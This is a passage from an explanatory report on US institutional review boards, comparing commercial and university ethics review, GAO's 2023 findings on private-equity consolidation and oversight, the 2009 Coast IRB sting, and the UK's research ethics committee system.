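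Universities can also sell reviews to other sites, at very different prices. The Medical University of South Carolina (2025) charges $4,000 for each outside site when it serves as the single IRB, more than twice WCG's standard site fee. The University of Virginia charges $1,000.

A university IRB has less reason to worry that faculty will take their studies elsewhere, since they usually need the university's permission to use another IRB. But the university wants research money and prestige, and it may own shares in a company whose trial its IRB is reviewing. IRB members may also have to judge a colleague's work. GAO cites a 2015 survey of IRB members at academic institutions in which 25 percent of those with conflicts of interest had voted on a study that involved such a conflict.

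### What GAO counted

In 2020, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders and Sherrod Brown raised concerns about for-profit boards, particularly about private equity firms buying and merging them, according to Penn Medicine. GAO investigated at their request and reported in January 2023. It analyzed federal data and collected information from 11 experts, seven organizations involved in research, and 11 organizations that run IRBs. It warned that the interviewees' views weren't necessarily representative.

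GAO classified boards as university, hospital, government, private or independent. Private boards belonged to organizations such as research foundations. Independent boards included both for-profit and nonprofit ones, but Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* drops this distinction when it attributes the growth GAO found to "commercial" IRBs.

GAO's main percentages each have a different denominator.

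| Independent boards' share | Share of what? |
|---|---|
| 2 percent in April 2021 | The 2,303 active US boards that reported reviewing at least one HHS-supported or FDA-regulated study; 47 were independent |
| 25 percent in 2012, 48 percent in 2021 | Investigators' forms naming the IRB for their part of an investigational drug study |
| 28 percent in 2012, 53 percent in 2021 | Investigational drug applications, with each application counted once a year and divided among the types of board that reviewed it |

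The widely quoted 48 percent is therefore a share of forms, and a drug trial with 50 investigators can produce 50 times as many forms as a trial with one. GAO's second calculation gave each application equal weight. If four university boards and one independent board reviewed research under an application, it counted as 80 percent university and 20 percent independent. Independent boards' share was slightly higher by this method, so a few very large trials can't explain their growth.

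Both calculations use data from the FDA center that regulates most drugs. They leave out medical devices, products handled by the FDA's biologics center, and research the FDA doesn't regulate, such as most surveys. Submitting the form to the FDA is also voluntary. GAO couldn't calculate shares for all research because the federal registry of IRBs was too unreliable.

The pandemic may have raised independent boards' share of forms, which was 41 percent in 2020 and rose seven percentage points in 2021. FDA officials said restrictions at universities and hospitals might have reduced the number of trials those institutions' boards reviewed. But according to GAO, the FDA again found in its own assessment, completed in May 2024, that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates.

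### How 17 boards became two companies

Private equity firms buy companies, often merge them with others, and aim to sell them at a profit. Independent IRBs attracted these firms as the boards' profits grew. Many boards were small and did similar work, so a firm could buy several and merge them.

Western IRB and Copernicus Group IRB merged in 2012 to form WCG, which had acquired four more independent boards by the time of GAO's report. Advarra began in 2017 with the merger of Chesapeake and Schulman Associates, which had already bought six boards between them, and it later bought three more. Together the two companies had absorbed 17 boards, including the four that merged to form them.

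In April 2021, 31 organizations had independent boards on the federal registry, but GAO estimated that only 19 were still operating them at the time of its review. WCG and Advarra, both backed by private equity, accounted for about 92 percent of the drug research that independent boards reviewed in 2021. Independent boards had 48 percent of the forms or 53 percent of the weighted applications, so the two companies reviewed roughly 44 to 49 percent of all drug research. GAO doesn't give each company's share.

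Some of the people GAO interviewed thought private investment had improved the boards by paying for well-trained staff. Officials at two IRBs without private equity owners said it had also paid for training that benefited other boards. But most of the experts worried that pressure for profit or speed could make boards less attentive to possible harm. GAO didn't test whether this had happened. *The US Government Accountability Office Recommends Actions to Improve Federal Oversight* (2023), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, concluded that GAO had not fully confirmed the senators' suspicions.

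### Why a large board has an advantage

A board reviewing a 50-site trial needs enough staff to collect local information, prepare consent forms, send every site its documents, and respond when a site joins late or an investigator leaves. A company that reviews hundreds of trials can keep specialists and software for this work and meet several times a week. A hospital board that acts as a single IRB twice a year would find this hard to afford. A public university may also be unable to hire quickly, which is partly why StrokeNet added an independent IRB.

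Boards also benefit from existing relationships with hospitals. Suppose a sponsor can choose between two boards for a trial at 20 hospitals. One already has working arrangements with 16 of them, and the other with two. The sponsor will probably prefer the first board, even if both give equally good reviews, because it has fewer arrangements left to set up. Once the trial is under way, that board will have arrangements with all 20 hospitals, which makes it more attractive for the next trial. Standard agreements such as SMART IRB reduce this advantage, but hospitals still have to learn each board's forms and procedures.

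### Did the single IRB mandates cause the growth?

Independent boards were growing long before NIH required single review in 2018. The oldest dates from 1968. In 1981 the FDA extended its review requirement to research outside institutions, including trials in private doctors' offices, where there was usually no hospital board. By around 1989, drug companies were spending more on clinical trials than NIH's entire budget. New protocols at the 11 independent boards in the 1998 report had increased by an average of 36 percent in two years. These boards reported deciding in about 11 days, compared with 37 at the academic medical centers that the inspectors visited.

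Two later federal actions also helped. The FDA encouraged central review in 2006, and OHRP then made clear that it would hold an outside board, not the hospital relying on it, responsible for the board's violations of the Common Rule. Some of GAO's interviewees said this made hospitals more willing to hand a review to an outside board.

The mandates also don't explain GAO's drug figures well. They cover federally funded studies, while 68 percent of the research in the drug data was for products intended for sale. Independent boards reviewed a larger share of that commercial research than of the rest.

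The mandates may have contributed indirectly. Once a hospital has a process for relying on outside boards in NIH studies, it can use the same process for a company's trial. Some experts also told GAO that independent boards were more likely to win single-IRB work because they had more experience with multisite studies. But independent boards' share of forms was rising by an average of two percentage points a year between 2012 and 2020. The larger increase in 2021 came a year after the Common Rule mandate took effect, when the pandemic was also disrupting university research, and GAO's data can't separate the effects of the mandate and the pandemic. The mandates probably added to a trend that company-funded trials had already established.

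### Business ties in 2026

The companies that own IRBs also sell other services to the sponsors whose studies they review. Advarra charges $3,000 to draft the main consent form for a later-stage drug trial, more than it charges for the initial review of the protocol. It also offers consulting and data monitoring committees. WCG's 2026 price list includes evaluations of a sponsor's proposed trial sites for up to $25,000 and biosafety reviews for $8,376 for a US site. A sponsor dissatisfied with the ethics review could take this business elsewhere too. Some independent boards told GAO that they separate their members from the staff who provide such services.

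In March 2026 Advarra formed a partnership with ICON, a contract research company. Such companies run trials for sponsors, which can include designing the protocol and choosing or monitoring the sites. Contract research companies already owned some independent boards in 1998. If a company that manages trials also recommends an IRB, the board has a reason to please that company as well as the sponsor.

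New boards such as Sophos give sponsors another option. GAO's figures for the two largest companies end in 2021, so they can't show whether those companies have lost much business to newcomers.

### How closely does the government watch?

From fiscal year 2010 through 2021, the FDA completed an average of 133 inspections a year, covering roughly 13 percent of the organizations whose boards it oversees. OHRP averaged seven a year, covering less than 1 percent of the organizations it oversees. With three or four people working on compliance, OHRP aimed for three to four routine inspections a year. At four a year, it would take about 410 years to inspect all 1,641 organizations it oversees.

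OHRP's inspections are more thorough than the FDA's. OHRP teams examine 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet, while an FDA inspector looks at no more than three protocols. Three protocols may be a useful sample at a small hospital, but they are much less informative at a company that reviews thousands of studies.

Inspections also weren't proportional to the amount of research each type of board reviewed. Hospital boards received 47 percent of the FDA's inspections over those years, though their share of the forms in the drug data fell from 15 percent in 2012 to 7 percent in 2021. OHRP completed its first routine inspection of an independent board in 2022 and found violations. It hadn't done so earlier partly because its authority over independent boards had been unclear until 2018.

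The FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 7 percent of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4 percent of inspections overall. Inspectors don't choose boards at random, so we can't tell from these percentages which type is safer. The FDA most often cited problems with meeting minutes and written procedures.

GAO made four recommendations. By December 2025, their status was:

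- **Correct the registry.** OHRP should make sure boards accurately report how many studies they review. One organization with eight boards had reported its combined total for each of them, making it look eight times as busy as it was. OHRP had drafted a new form, but said staff cuts had slowed the work. GAO considered this partly addressed.
- **Assess OHRP's inspections.** OHRP should work out each year whether it inspects enough boards. It was still developing a method, and the recommendation remained open.
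- **Assess the FDA's inspections.** The FDA had done an assessment and planned to inspect independent boards at least once every five years. GAO considered this partly addressed and was waiting for written procedures.
- **Find ways to measure effectiveness.** HHS had consulted its advisers and held a public meeting of experts. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had not adopted any new measure.

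The FDA's plan to inspect independent boards every five years may need few extra inspections. If 19 organizations still run these boards, visiting each one every five years would take about four inspections a year. The FDA could already be doing four, because it found that independent boards made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected in the years it assessed, at roughly 100 inspections a year.

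## Do IRBs that compete for clients lower their standards?

Nobody has shown that competition leads IRBs to approve studies they should refuse. Critics of commercial IRBs have a plausible account of how it could happen, and good evidence supports parts of it. But we know very little about what a board does when a careful review might drive away a client.

### How competition could weaken review

Suppose a drug company can send a trial to either of two boards. One takes five days and asks for few changes, while the other takes three weeks and wants an extra safety test, which would make the trial more expensive. If the company sends this trial and the next ten to the quicker board, the stricter board must either lose the business or ask for fewer changes.

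For competition to lower standards in this way, five things have to be true:

- The applicant can choose the board.
- The applicant prefers quick approval with few changes.
- The applicant can tell which boards provide it.
- The applicant can't judge how well a board protects participants, or has little reason to care.
- Boards change their decisions to win or keep clients.

Applicants can usually choose their IRB, especially when a company is paying for its own trial. They can see how fast a board is, because boards advertise their turnaround times. Leniency is harder to see in advance, but a company that sends a board many trials will learn how often it asks for changes. The company can't easily learn how well the board protects participants, since researchers have no accepted measure of this. The company has some reason to care, because an injured participant can sue and a badly designed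 trial can produce useless data.

A board can also compete on speed without lowering its standards, by meeting more often, hiring more staff or helping applicants with their paperwork.

### What do applicants look for?

Between January 2008 and March 2009, GAO tested the IRB system undercover, as Kutz (2009) told a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*. Investigators invented an IRB with a website, a mailbox and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol, hoping to add a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery. Five other companies asked about its services.

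The company chose the fake board for its low price and quick turnaround, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing record, *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012). The board, whose president was a three-legged dog named Trooper, could have approved the new clinic without registering with any federal agency, because the research was privately funded and didn't involve a product that FDA regulates. GAO turned the company down and destroyed its documents.

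So at least one applicant was willing to choose a board for its speed and price without finding out who was on it. We can't tell how common this is, because nobody knows how many companies saw the advertisements and ignored them.

University boards can also see speed as good for business. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 IRB chairs, administrators and members at 34 NIH-funded institutions. One interviewee said that drug companies bring more research to a board with a good track record, so "from a business perspective, faster turn-around pays off". The interviewee added that everyone benefits as long as the quality of review doesn't suffer, and envied a board at a contract research organization, which was quicker and had more resources.

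Almost all of Klitzman's interviewees thought commercial boards had a financial conflict of interest, and many feared that these boards had lower standards. One had heard a colleague in a multisite trial say that the university's IRB wouldn't approve a design that private boards would accept. If companies talk this way among themselves, they may well know which boards are lenient. But the remark is secondhand, and the interviewees worked at institutions whose boards may compete with commercial ones. Klitzman also didn't observe meetings or examine records.

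His interviewees described a different weakness in their own boards. One co-chair said that when an investigator came in to explain his study, the men were so friendly that it was "like a locker room". She wondered whether a regional board with no personal ties would be stricter. A university board may therefore go easy on an applicant because of personal ties, even without competing for clients.

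### Do applicants switch boards after an unfavorable review?

IRB shopping means choosing or changing the reviewing IRB to get an easier or faster approval. In 1998 the HHS Inspector General reported hearing of "a few situations" in which sponsors or researchers who disliked one board's review had moved to another board without telling it about the earlier review. The Inspector General wanted a rule requiring them to disclose earlier reviews.

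FDA asked for comments on the idea in March 2002. It noted that the Inspector General had no objection to seeking a second opinion and was worried only that the second board wouldn't know about the first board's concerns. For example, a member of the first board might know of animal studies suggesting that a drug is more dangerous than the consent form implies. A second board without that expertise could miss the danger unless someone passed on the first board's reasons.

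Writing a rule would have been difficult, however. FDA asked whether applicants should disclose only refusals or also approvals and requests for changes. A rule would also have had to settle whether researchers must report a refusal of the same protocol by another site's board, if they knew of it. A second board might defer to a famous hospital's decision even if it was mistaken. And FDA would struggle to enforce the rule, since it might never learn of the earlier review.

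FDA's proposal received 55 comments. Most of the commenters had little or no firsthand knowledge of IRB shopping and didn't consider it a significant problem. Many worried that exchanging information between boards would add work, particularly for studies with many sites, and that waiting for the information would cause delays. OHRP also said it had no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly in HHS-funded research. In January 2006 FDA announced that it was withdrawing the proposal because it had concluded that IRB shopping either didn't happen or wasn't enough of a problem to justify a rule.

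Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, objected that FDA had simply believed comments mainly from the industry. Universities had also commented, including through COGR, an association of more than 145 research universities, but they had their own interest in avoiding extra work for their boards.

Few commenters had seen IRB shopping, which isn't surprising. The first board may know only that an applicant has withdrawn, and the second may not know about the first. The applicant knows what happened but has no reason to tell FDA. Some of Klitzman's interviewees did suspect industry-funded investigators of shopping, though they disagreed about whether it lowered the quality of review.

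A company can also avoid a strict board from the start. It then has no unfavorable review to disclose, so the rule FDA considered would have made no difference.

### The three boards that GAO tested

GAO's investigators also posed as a medical device company and wrote a protocol for Adhesiabloc, an imaginary gel that was supposed to help women heal after surgery. While the surgeon was out of the room, someone else would pour a liter of it into the patient's abdomen. The subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, said the investigators had modeled the protocol on a real study of a product that FDA withdrew from the market after deaths and infections.

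They sent the study to three independent boards, chosen because they seemed to require less initial paperwork than others. Coast IRB, a for-profit company in Colorado, asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the study by seven votes to none. Its minutes described the gel as "probably very safe". The device company had falsely claimed that FDA had already cleared the device, and Coast didn't check. According to Stupak, the doctor who reviewed the study told colleagues that a lack of FDA approval wouldn't change his recommendation. Coast's chair voted for the study without reading the full protocol.

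The other two boards rejected the protocol. One asked for the results of the animal tests it mentioned, and the other asked for a diagram of the surgeon's incisions. A member of one board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But Kutz reports that none of the three boards questioned the researcher's invented résumé or medical license, which was 19 years old.

Coast had advertised its speed. Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, had told congressional staff that its members decided on protocols within 24 to 48 hours of receiving them, though he gave a less definite answer at the hearing. It had sent customers a coupon for a free review, worth $1,300, with the slogan "coast through your next study". Its revenue in 2008 was $9.3 million.

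Dueber told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the members were independent contractors who knew nothing about Coast's income, and that the coupon didn't influence their decisions. He said Coast had followed FDA's rules, which didn't require it to verify a doctor's credentials. Coast said in a PR Newswire press release, *Coast IRB tells congressional committee sting operation was illegal and harmful*, that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. After the subcommittee wrote to Coast, Coast's staff took only three or four hours to find that the company, phone numbers and license were fake.

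Coast's failure fits the critics' account, but the test can't show that competition caused it, because GAO didn't test a volunteer board at a hospital, which might have been just as careless. Representative Joe Barton said at the hearing that two of the boards GAO investigated seemed to focus on speed in their advertising. Only Coast approved the study, so at least one of those two was careful enough to refuse it.

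Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate. If GAO had picked them at random, one approval out of three would give a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate of about 1 to 91 percent. GAO chose these boards because their paperwork was light, so even that wide range may not apply to independent boards in general.

### Is profit the problem?

About a year and a half before the test began, Emanuel, Lemmens and Elliott debated commercial review in *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (PLoS Medicine, 2006). Lemmens and Elliott argued that the boards have the same conflict of interest they are supposed to guard against, because their income comes from companies that want approval. They said regulation was too weak to contain this conflict, since almost anyone who could assemble five suitable people could open a board, and a company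 that found one board too strict could go to another.

They described three scandals:

- A contract research company paid undocumented immigrants to take part in drug trials in a converted motel in Miami. The wife of one of its vice presidents owned a board that approved some of the company's trials.
- The owner of the Fabre Research Clinic founded the board that oversaw its research, and its members included his business partner and his lawyer. FDA closed the clinic after investigating a participant's death.
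- A contract research company in Basel recruited asylum seekers and gave some participants consent forms in languages they didn't understand. Its director was also the local director of the board that approved the research.

In all three cases, people running the trials had close personal ties to the board. A company has no need to shop around for a board when its vice president is married to the board's owner. These cases are good reasons to stop researchers from controlling their own reviewers, but they provide little evidence about boards that compete for clients they don't know.

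Emanuel replied that a board's profit status is a tax designation and doesn't indicate its quality. He argued that university boards also have conflicts of interest, such as judging colleagues' work, and that many of them charge companies for reviews too. He complained that his opponents had no data on the major commercial boards, only anecdotes about a few bad companies.

Emanuel's own evidence was also weak. He wrote that FDA had sent one warning letter to a for-profit board and hundreds to boards at nonprofit institutions. But there were far more nonprofit boards. Independent boards made up only 2 percent of active boards in 2021. If their share was similar in 2006 and FDA had sent 200 letters to other boards, independent boards would have received about four at the same rate. One letter is better than four, but the difference is much smaller than Emanuel's comparison suggests. GAO's later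 figures point the other way, since FDA took official action after a larger share of its inspections of independent boards than of other boards.

Emanuel also made two claims about OHRP that Shamoo and Woeckner (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, checked with its director, Bernard Schwetz. Emanuel had written that OHRP asked Western IRB, a commercial board, to re-review protocols at universities whose research OHRP had suspended, and he took this as a sign that OHRP trusted the board. Schwetz said OHRP had never asked Western IRB to do this for any institution. Emanuel had also correctly noted that OHRP had never suspended a for-profit board, but it had never suspended a nonprofit board either, because it regulates institutions.

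Shamoo and Woeckner then listed cases in which Western IRB had overseen research by doctors who were later convicted of fraud. These cases don't show that Western IRB was a bad board. Its founder claimed that it reviewed more than half of all new drug submissions to the FDA, so it would probably have overseen research involved in many scandals even if it was as careful as any other board.

The most relevant example is in Lemmens and Elliott's reply to Emanuel, which cites a Bloomberg Markets report that Western IRB reversed a decision under pressure from a sponsor while reviewing protocols for Johns Hopkins University. Alternate members had dominated the panel that reversed it. Critics fear this kind of influence, but this is one press report about one decision, and a board can also reverse itself because its first decision was wrong.

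Members of a Canadian for-profit board disputed that they worked for the sponsors. Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, explained that their company paid them for their time, gave them no share of its profits and didn't let its owners vote. These rules remove a member's direct financial reason to approve a particular study, but they don't stop the company from choosing members clients like or replacing those who cause trouble. Lemmens and Elliott pointed out that this board had approved a Montreal trial of an immune-suppressing drug in which several participants caught tuberculosis. Critics had faulted the board for not requiring basic tuberculosis screening.

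Hill (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, thought a board's size was more of a problem than money. Her local board had seen consent forms that central or for-profit boards had approved with obvious errors, including one in eight-point type for a study of elderly people. She doubted that one board could monitor how researchers obtained consent at sites across the country. A large nonprofit board would have the same difficulty.

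Both sides of the original debate agreed that there were no good data. Emanuel thought it was therefore unfair to condemn commercial boards, since nobody had shown that they did worse. Lemmens and Elliott thought the lack of evidence was the reason for conflict-of-interest rules. We can rarely prove that money influenced a board member, so it is safer not to put members in a position where it could. A judge who owns shares in a company should step aside from its case for the same reason, even if nobody can show that she would rule unfairly.

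The argument for a precautionary rule is strong, but it applies to more than commercial boards. A university that charges companies for reviews and wants to host their trials has a similar conflict of interest. Lemmens and Elliott accepted that university boards had conflicts, but didn't think this excused a system with conflicts built into it.

### What the two largest companies told the senators

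In November 2019, Senators Warren, Brown and Sanders wrote to WCG and Advarra, the companies that dominate commercial review. The senators were worried that private equity owners might put speed ahead of thoroughness, and they asked for information about approvals, procedures and measures of quality over the previous five years (Coons 2020, *Government Accountability Office to Study For-Profit IRBs at Senators' Request*).

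They also asked about studies that charge patients to take part. Advarra's chief compliance officer had mentioned one with a fee of $7,000 and another with a fee of more than $250,000. Such fees can exclude poor patients and encourage researchers to exaggerate a treatment's benefits.

Advarra answered that it knew of only nine such studies among those it had reviewed. It said it had refused four and approved two after requiring significant revisions, and that the other three were withdrawn or put on hold. These figures show that a commercial board sometimes refuses paying clients, but they cover only nine unusual studies and come from the company itself. Critics on Twitter had pointed out that Advarra approved a study of a cell therapy for lung disease in which patients had to pay for the treatment.

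WCG assured the senators that it followed all the regulations and that no panel member had a financial interest in the studies they reviewed. The senators complained that both companies had offered generalities and little data. In June 2020 they asked GAO to investigate, among other things, how the procedures and outcomes of commercial and academic boards differed.

That year Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Stephen Rosenfeld, then chair of SACHRP, published their own analysis. According to Penn Medicine's summary, they thought that all boards faced pressure to move quickly, but that private equity owners added a duty to investors and a desire for fast returns. They thought it was hard to say whether this was harming participants.

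A later New York Times investigation (2025) found that WCG had approved trials for one of its owners. GTMR's *Private equity* (2025), a summary of the investigation, identifies the sponsor as the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose corporate parent owns part of WCG. Sarah Babb, a sociologist who studies review boards, told the newspaper that this sounded like "a grave conflict of interest". As in the 2006 scandals, the conflict came from ownership, and a board might find it hard to refuse its owner's study even if it had no competitors.

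In July 2026 the philanthropy Arnold Ventures published a brief calling for stricter oversight of IRBs. The brief is an advocacy document and has no new evidence about how commercial boards decide. Arnold Ventures argues that these boards' financial incentive to approve research conflicts with their duty to protect participants, but acknowledges that local boards also face pressure and often lack resources. It wants HHS to set performance standards for all boards, whoever owns them, and to require them to consider data from similar failed studies before approving a new one.

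### Has anyone compared their decisions?

No published study seems to have given commercial and university boards the same protocols and compared their decisions. Emanuel said in 2006 that nobody had done this, and GAO didn't do it for its 2023 report either. Lemmens surveyed for-profit boards in 1997, and several cooperated, but Lemmens and Elliott say much of the information remained secret.

Published approval rates would be weak evidence of whether commercial boards have lower standards. Suppose a commercial board refuses 1 percent of the studies it receives and a university board refuses 3 percent. The commercial board could be more lenient, or it might receive better protocols, because drug companies employ people to write them and often discuss them with the FDA first. Refusal rates also don't measure most of what boards do, since a board can usually ask for changes instead. Sending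 the same mock protocols to both kinds of board would be a fairer test.

### What might keep a board from being lenient?

A board that is caught approving a dangerous study can lose its clients. On 14 April 2009, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies of FDA-regulated products and to let no new participants join existing ones. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) reports about 300 active studies with some 3,000 investigators. FDA knew of no participants in those studies who lacked adequate protection and called its action precautionary.

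Coast lost several large customers and had decided to close by the end of the month, according to Koustas's *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (2009). *Coast IRB closes doors* (The Gray Sheet, 2009) reports that the biotech company Genentech was one of those customers and that Coast's remaining work went to Chesapeake IRB. Chesapeake later became part of Advarra.

A year earlier, in March 2008, FDA (2008) had sent Coast a warning letter about its use of expedited review and its incomplete minutes. FDA barred Coast from expedited reviews for just over two months, according to *FDA briefly suspends IRB's ability to do expedited reviews* (2008). Coast still took in $9.3 million that year. Its clients seem to have left only after a congressional hearing made the company notorious, which suggests that an IRB loses more business from a public scandal than from ordinary carelessness.

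Fear of exposure deters leniency only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose leniency brings a board an extra $500,000 in profit each year, and a scandal would destroy a business worth $10 million to its owners. Leniency is then profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeds 5 percent a year. If FDA inspects the board every five years and has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the problem each time, the chance is only 2 percent a year. These numbers are invented, but FDA's inspections are so limited that the real chance could be low.

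Accreditation and registration offer limited protection. Emanuel saw it as a good sign that four of the first eight fully accredited organizations were for-profit boards. But accreditors mainly look at policies and records, and Lemmens and Elliott call the system a soft form of self-regulation. Registration with HHS involved even less scrutiny. In 2009, three employees handled about 300 registrations and about 300 applications for assurances of compliance a month without checking whether the information was true, which is how Trooper's board got onto the federal list. One of the boards that refused the Adhesiabloc study said the fake company's HHS assurance number had made it seem credible.

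Injured participants can sue, and Western IRB settled one lawsuit over a psoriasis drug trial. Lemmens and Elliott argued in 2006 that such cases were rare, that most ended in confidential settlements, and that a company could earn far more by getting a drug to market sooner. Their argument applies better to drug companies than to boards, which earn much less from a trial and could find a large settlement harder to pay.

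Federal regulators were slow to enforce rules against the boards themselves. In March 2009, OHRP's *Office for Human Research Protections; Institutional Review Boards* (2009) asked for comments on whether the office should be able to hold IRBs and the organizations running them directly accountable. OHRP's authority over independent boards remained unclear until 2018.

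## Can a study have one review without its sponsor choosing the reviewer?

It can if someone else assigns the board, as some US research programs already do. The National Cancer Institute has its own central board for cancer trials, and StrokeNet's central board has approved 17 studies, according to Linke and colleagues. This arrangement keeps sponsors from shopping for a lenient board, and a board that repeatedly reviews the same kind of trial should get to know the risks.

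But every study in the program then waits in the same queue, and a researcher whose study the board refuses has nowhere else to take it unless the program provides a second board.

The United Kingdom has tried to avoid both problems by having many committees and no fees.

### One opinion from one of 84 committees

The UK's research ethics committees do much the same job as IRBs. The Health Research Authority (HRA) runs the committees for health research in England and works with similar bodies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The HRA counts 84 committees across the four nations, which use the same application website and procedures.

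The UK Health Departments' *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), in force since 28 April 2026, allows only one REC to review a proposal unless the law or an appeal requires another. In general, any REC in the network can give the opinion. One exception is that a designated Scottish REC must separately review any study that includes adults in both Scotland and England who can't consent for themselves.

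The network reviews drug trials and most research on National Health Service (NHS) patients. Universities and the Ministry of Defence have their own committees for much other research.

The committees may not charge or accept donations for a review that the rules require. Their members are volunteers, who can claim travel and care costs but not lost earnings. A committee therefore loses no income when researchers avoid it, and more applications only mean more unpaid work. This removes the main reason to please applicants, though members might still be lenient with a colleague or a famous hospital. Members must declare such interests and may have to leave the discussion.

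### How much choice do British applicants have?

UK applicants have quite a lot of choice over which committee reviews their study. The UK Health Departments Research Ethics Service's *Standard Operating Procedures for Research Ethics Committees* (2025) describes a booking system in which applicants answer questions about the study and are offered the first free meeting of a suitable committee anywhere in the UK. They can turn this down and wait for a committee they prefer, perhaps because it reviewed an earlier phase of the trial. Only studies with no significant ethical issues, which get a lighter review by a few members, must take the next available meeting.

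Another reason to pick a committee is that the applicant may already have discussed an unusual design with it, according to HRA's *Online Booking Service*, a web page last updated in September 2025. That reason is sensible, but accepting it would also let a company return to a committee it had found lenient. A new version of the procedures took effect in April 2026, according to HRA's *Research Ethics Committee*. The policy that took effect the same day says only that a managed process allocates applications and considers applicants' convenience as far as possible.

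So the UK hasn't abolished IRB shopping. It has removed the money that might lead a committee to encourage it.

Some studies need a committee with particular expertise. The service "flags" committees for certain kinds of research, such as studies involving prisoners, medical devices or tissue banks. For some research, including gene therapy trials, the law requires an authorized committee. For other research, the service strongly recommends a flagged committee, but an applicant can use a different one. That committee may then borrow a member or ask a specialist for advice.

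### How long is the queue?

A committee must give its first response within 30 days of receiving a valid application. If it asks for more information, it has another 10 days after the answer arrives. HRA reported that, in the year to March 2024, committees in England reviewed 2,445 applications at full meetings and took a median of 30 days to reach a final opinion. The 790 lighter reviews took a median of 21 days.

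Researchers may wait longer than these figures. If an applicant turns down the first available meeting, the official clock doesn't start until the closing date for the meeting they chose, and popular committees can be fully booked for more than a month. The clock also stops while the committee waits for answers. Hospitals must still make their own checks after the ethics review.

Having many interchangeable committees makes busy periods easier to handle. In the same year, volunteers from across the English committees held 14 extra meetings around the holidays and reviewed 63 applications in a median of 31 days.

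The service depends on a lot of unpaid work. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) reports that a typical study gets about 45 minutes at a meeting. If ten members attend, that is seven and a half hours of volunteers' time, not counting reading time. England had 883 members in March 2024, after recruiting 291 and losing 161 that year. The year before, more members left than joined. Taxpayers also pay for the staff who run the committees.

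### Would another committee have decided differently?

A study can often have one review without its sponsor choosing the reviewer. In 2008 the research ethics service began an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate to check how consistent its committees were. In later rounds, up to about 20 committees reviewed the same real application, which had already been through ethics review once.

Trace and Kolstoe analyzed the minutes from two rounds. They also analyzed a separate test in which researchers submitted WHEAT, a trial in premature babies, to 12 committees that didn't know they were being compared. For each committee, Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of its topics that came up at half or more of the committees.

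| Study | Committees | Approved, or asked for more information | Refused | Average share of topics that were common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 | 6 | 23% |
| A box for babies to sleep in beside their parents | 20 | 15 | 5 | 35% |
| WHEAT, on treatment around blood transfusions | 12 | 9 | 3 | 32% |

The committees that reviewed the herbal medicine study discussed 130 topics between them, and only eight came up at half or more of the meetings. These figures overstate the disagreement, because they count favorable and neutral remarks as well as objections. Also, a committee satisfied with the insurance might not have mentioned it.

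The refusals in the first two studies are also hard to interpret. The committees knew they were taking part in an exercise and couldn't question the researchers, who might have reassured them. The minutes of the herbal medicine reviews don't show why some committees refused the study when others only wanted more information.

WHEAT is better evidence. The researchers answered questions and changed the study in response to most requests, but wouldn't give up a few features they wanted to test. One was opt-out consent, which meant babies would join the trial unless their parents objected. All three committees that refused the trial thought this was unethical, and two of them thought it was wrong in any randomized trial. The other nine committees eventually accepted it.

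These committees followed the same procedures and used the same template for their minutes, so shared rules and management don't guarantee the same decision. When only one committee reviews each study, whether a trial like WHEAT is approved can depend on which committee it gets. An applicant who knew the nine committees' views on opt-out consent could choose one likely to approve the trial.

In late 2023 HRA tried a different format because the old one took up time in busy meetings and produced results too slowly. In an online survey, it asked individual members about a single issue, payments to young people in research, and 207 replied. The survey may help members agree on common problems, but it can't show how often whole committees would reach different decisions on the same application.

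### What can an applicant do after a refusal?

A British applicant can appeal, and a second committee then reviews the same application. The committees in England received seven appeals in the year to March 2024, and HRA allowed all of them to go ahead. Four applicants won approval, three of them after the second committee asked for changes or more information. The second committee refused one applicant again. The other two had applied for the lighter review, and HRA advised them to submit new applications because their original ones needed so many changes.

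The second committee reversed four of the five refusals it reconsidered. That doesn't mean most refusals are mistakes, because the applicants who appeal probably have the strongest cases. There were also only seven appeals from more than 3,200 applications.

The WHEAT results suggest how much a single appeal could reduce the chance of refusal. If a similar trial went to one of the 12 committees at random, the chance of refusal would be 3/12, or 25 percent. If a refusal could then be appealed to one of the other 11, also at random, the chance that both committees would refuse is 3/12 × 2/11, or about 4.5 percent.

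The appeal is an improvement only if opt-out consent is acceptable. In that case, it cuts the chance of a wrongful refusal from 25 percent to 4.5 percent; otherwise, it raises the chance of a wrongful approval from 75 percent to about 95 percent. An applicant who could keep trying new committees would always get approval by the fourth attempt.

Appeals can't correct a mistaken approval, because the researcher has no reason to appeal and the participants don't yet know about the study. A committee can withdraw its support if new information emerges. But UK Health Departments tell committees to take applications on trust and rely on others for some checks. The medicines regulator has the main legal responsibility for judging the safety of the trials it regulates, sponsors arrange the scientific review, and hospitals oversee the research on their premises. A British committee might therefore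 have missed the invented résumé that GAO sent to three American boards, leaving the hospital to catch it.

### The case for letting researchers choose

An American university researcher has fewer ways to challenge a board. After a refusal, the researcher has to persuade the same board to reconsider. A board can also hold up a study for months without refusing it, and unless the university agrees to rely on a different board, the researcher can only wait or give up.

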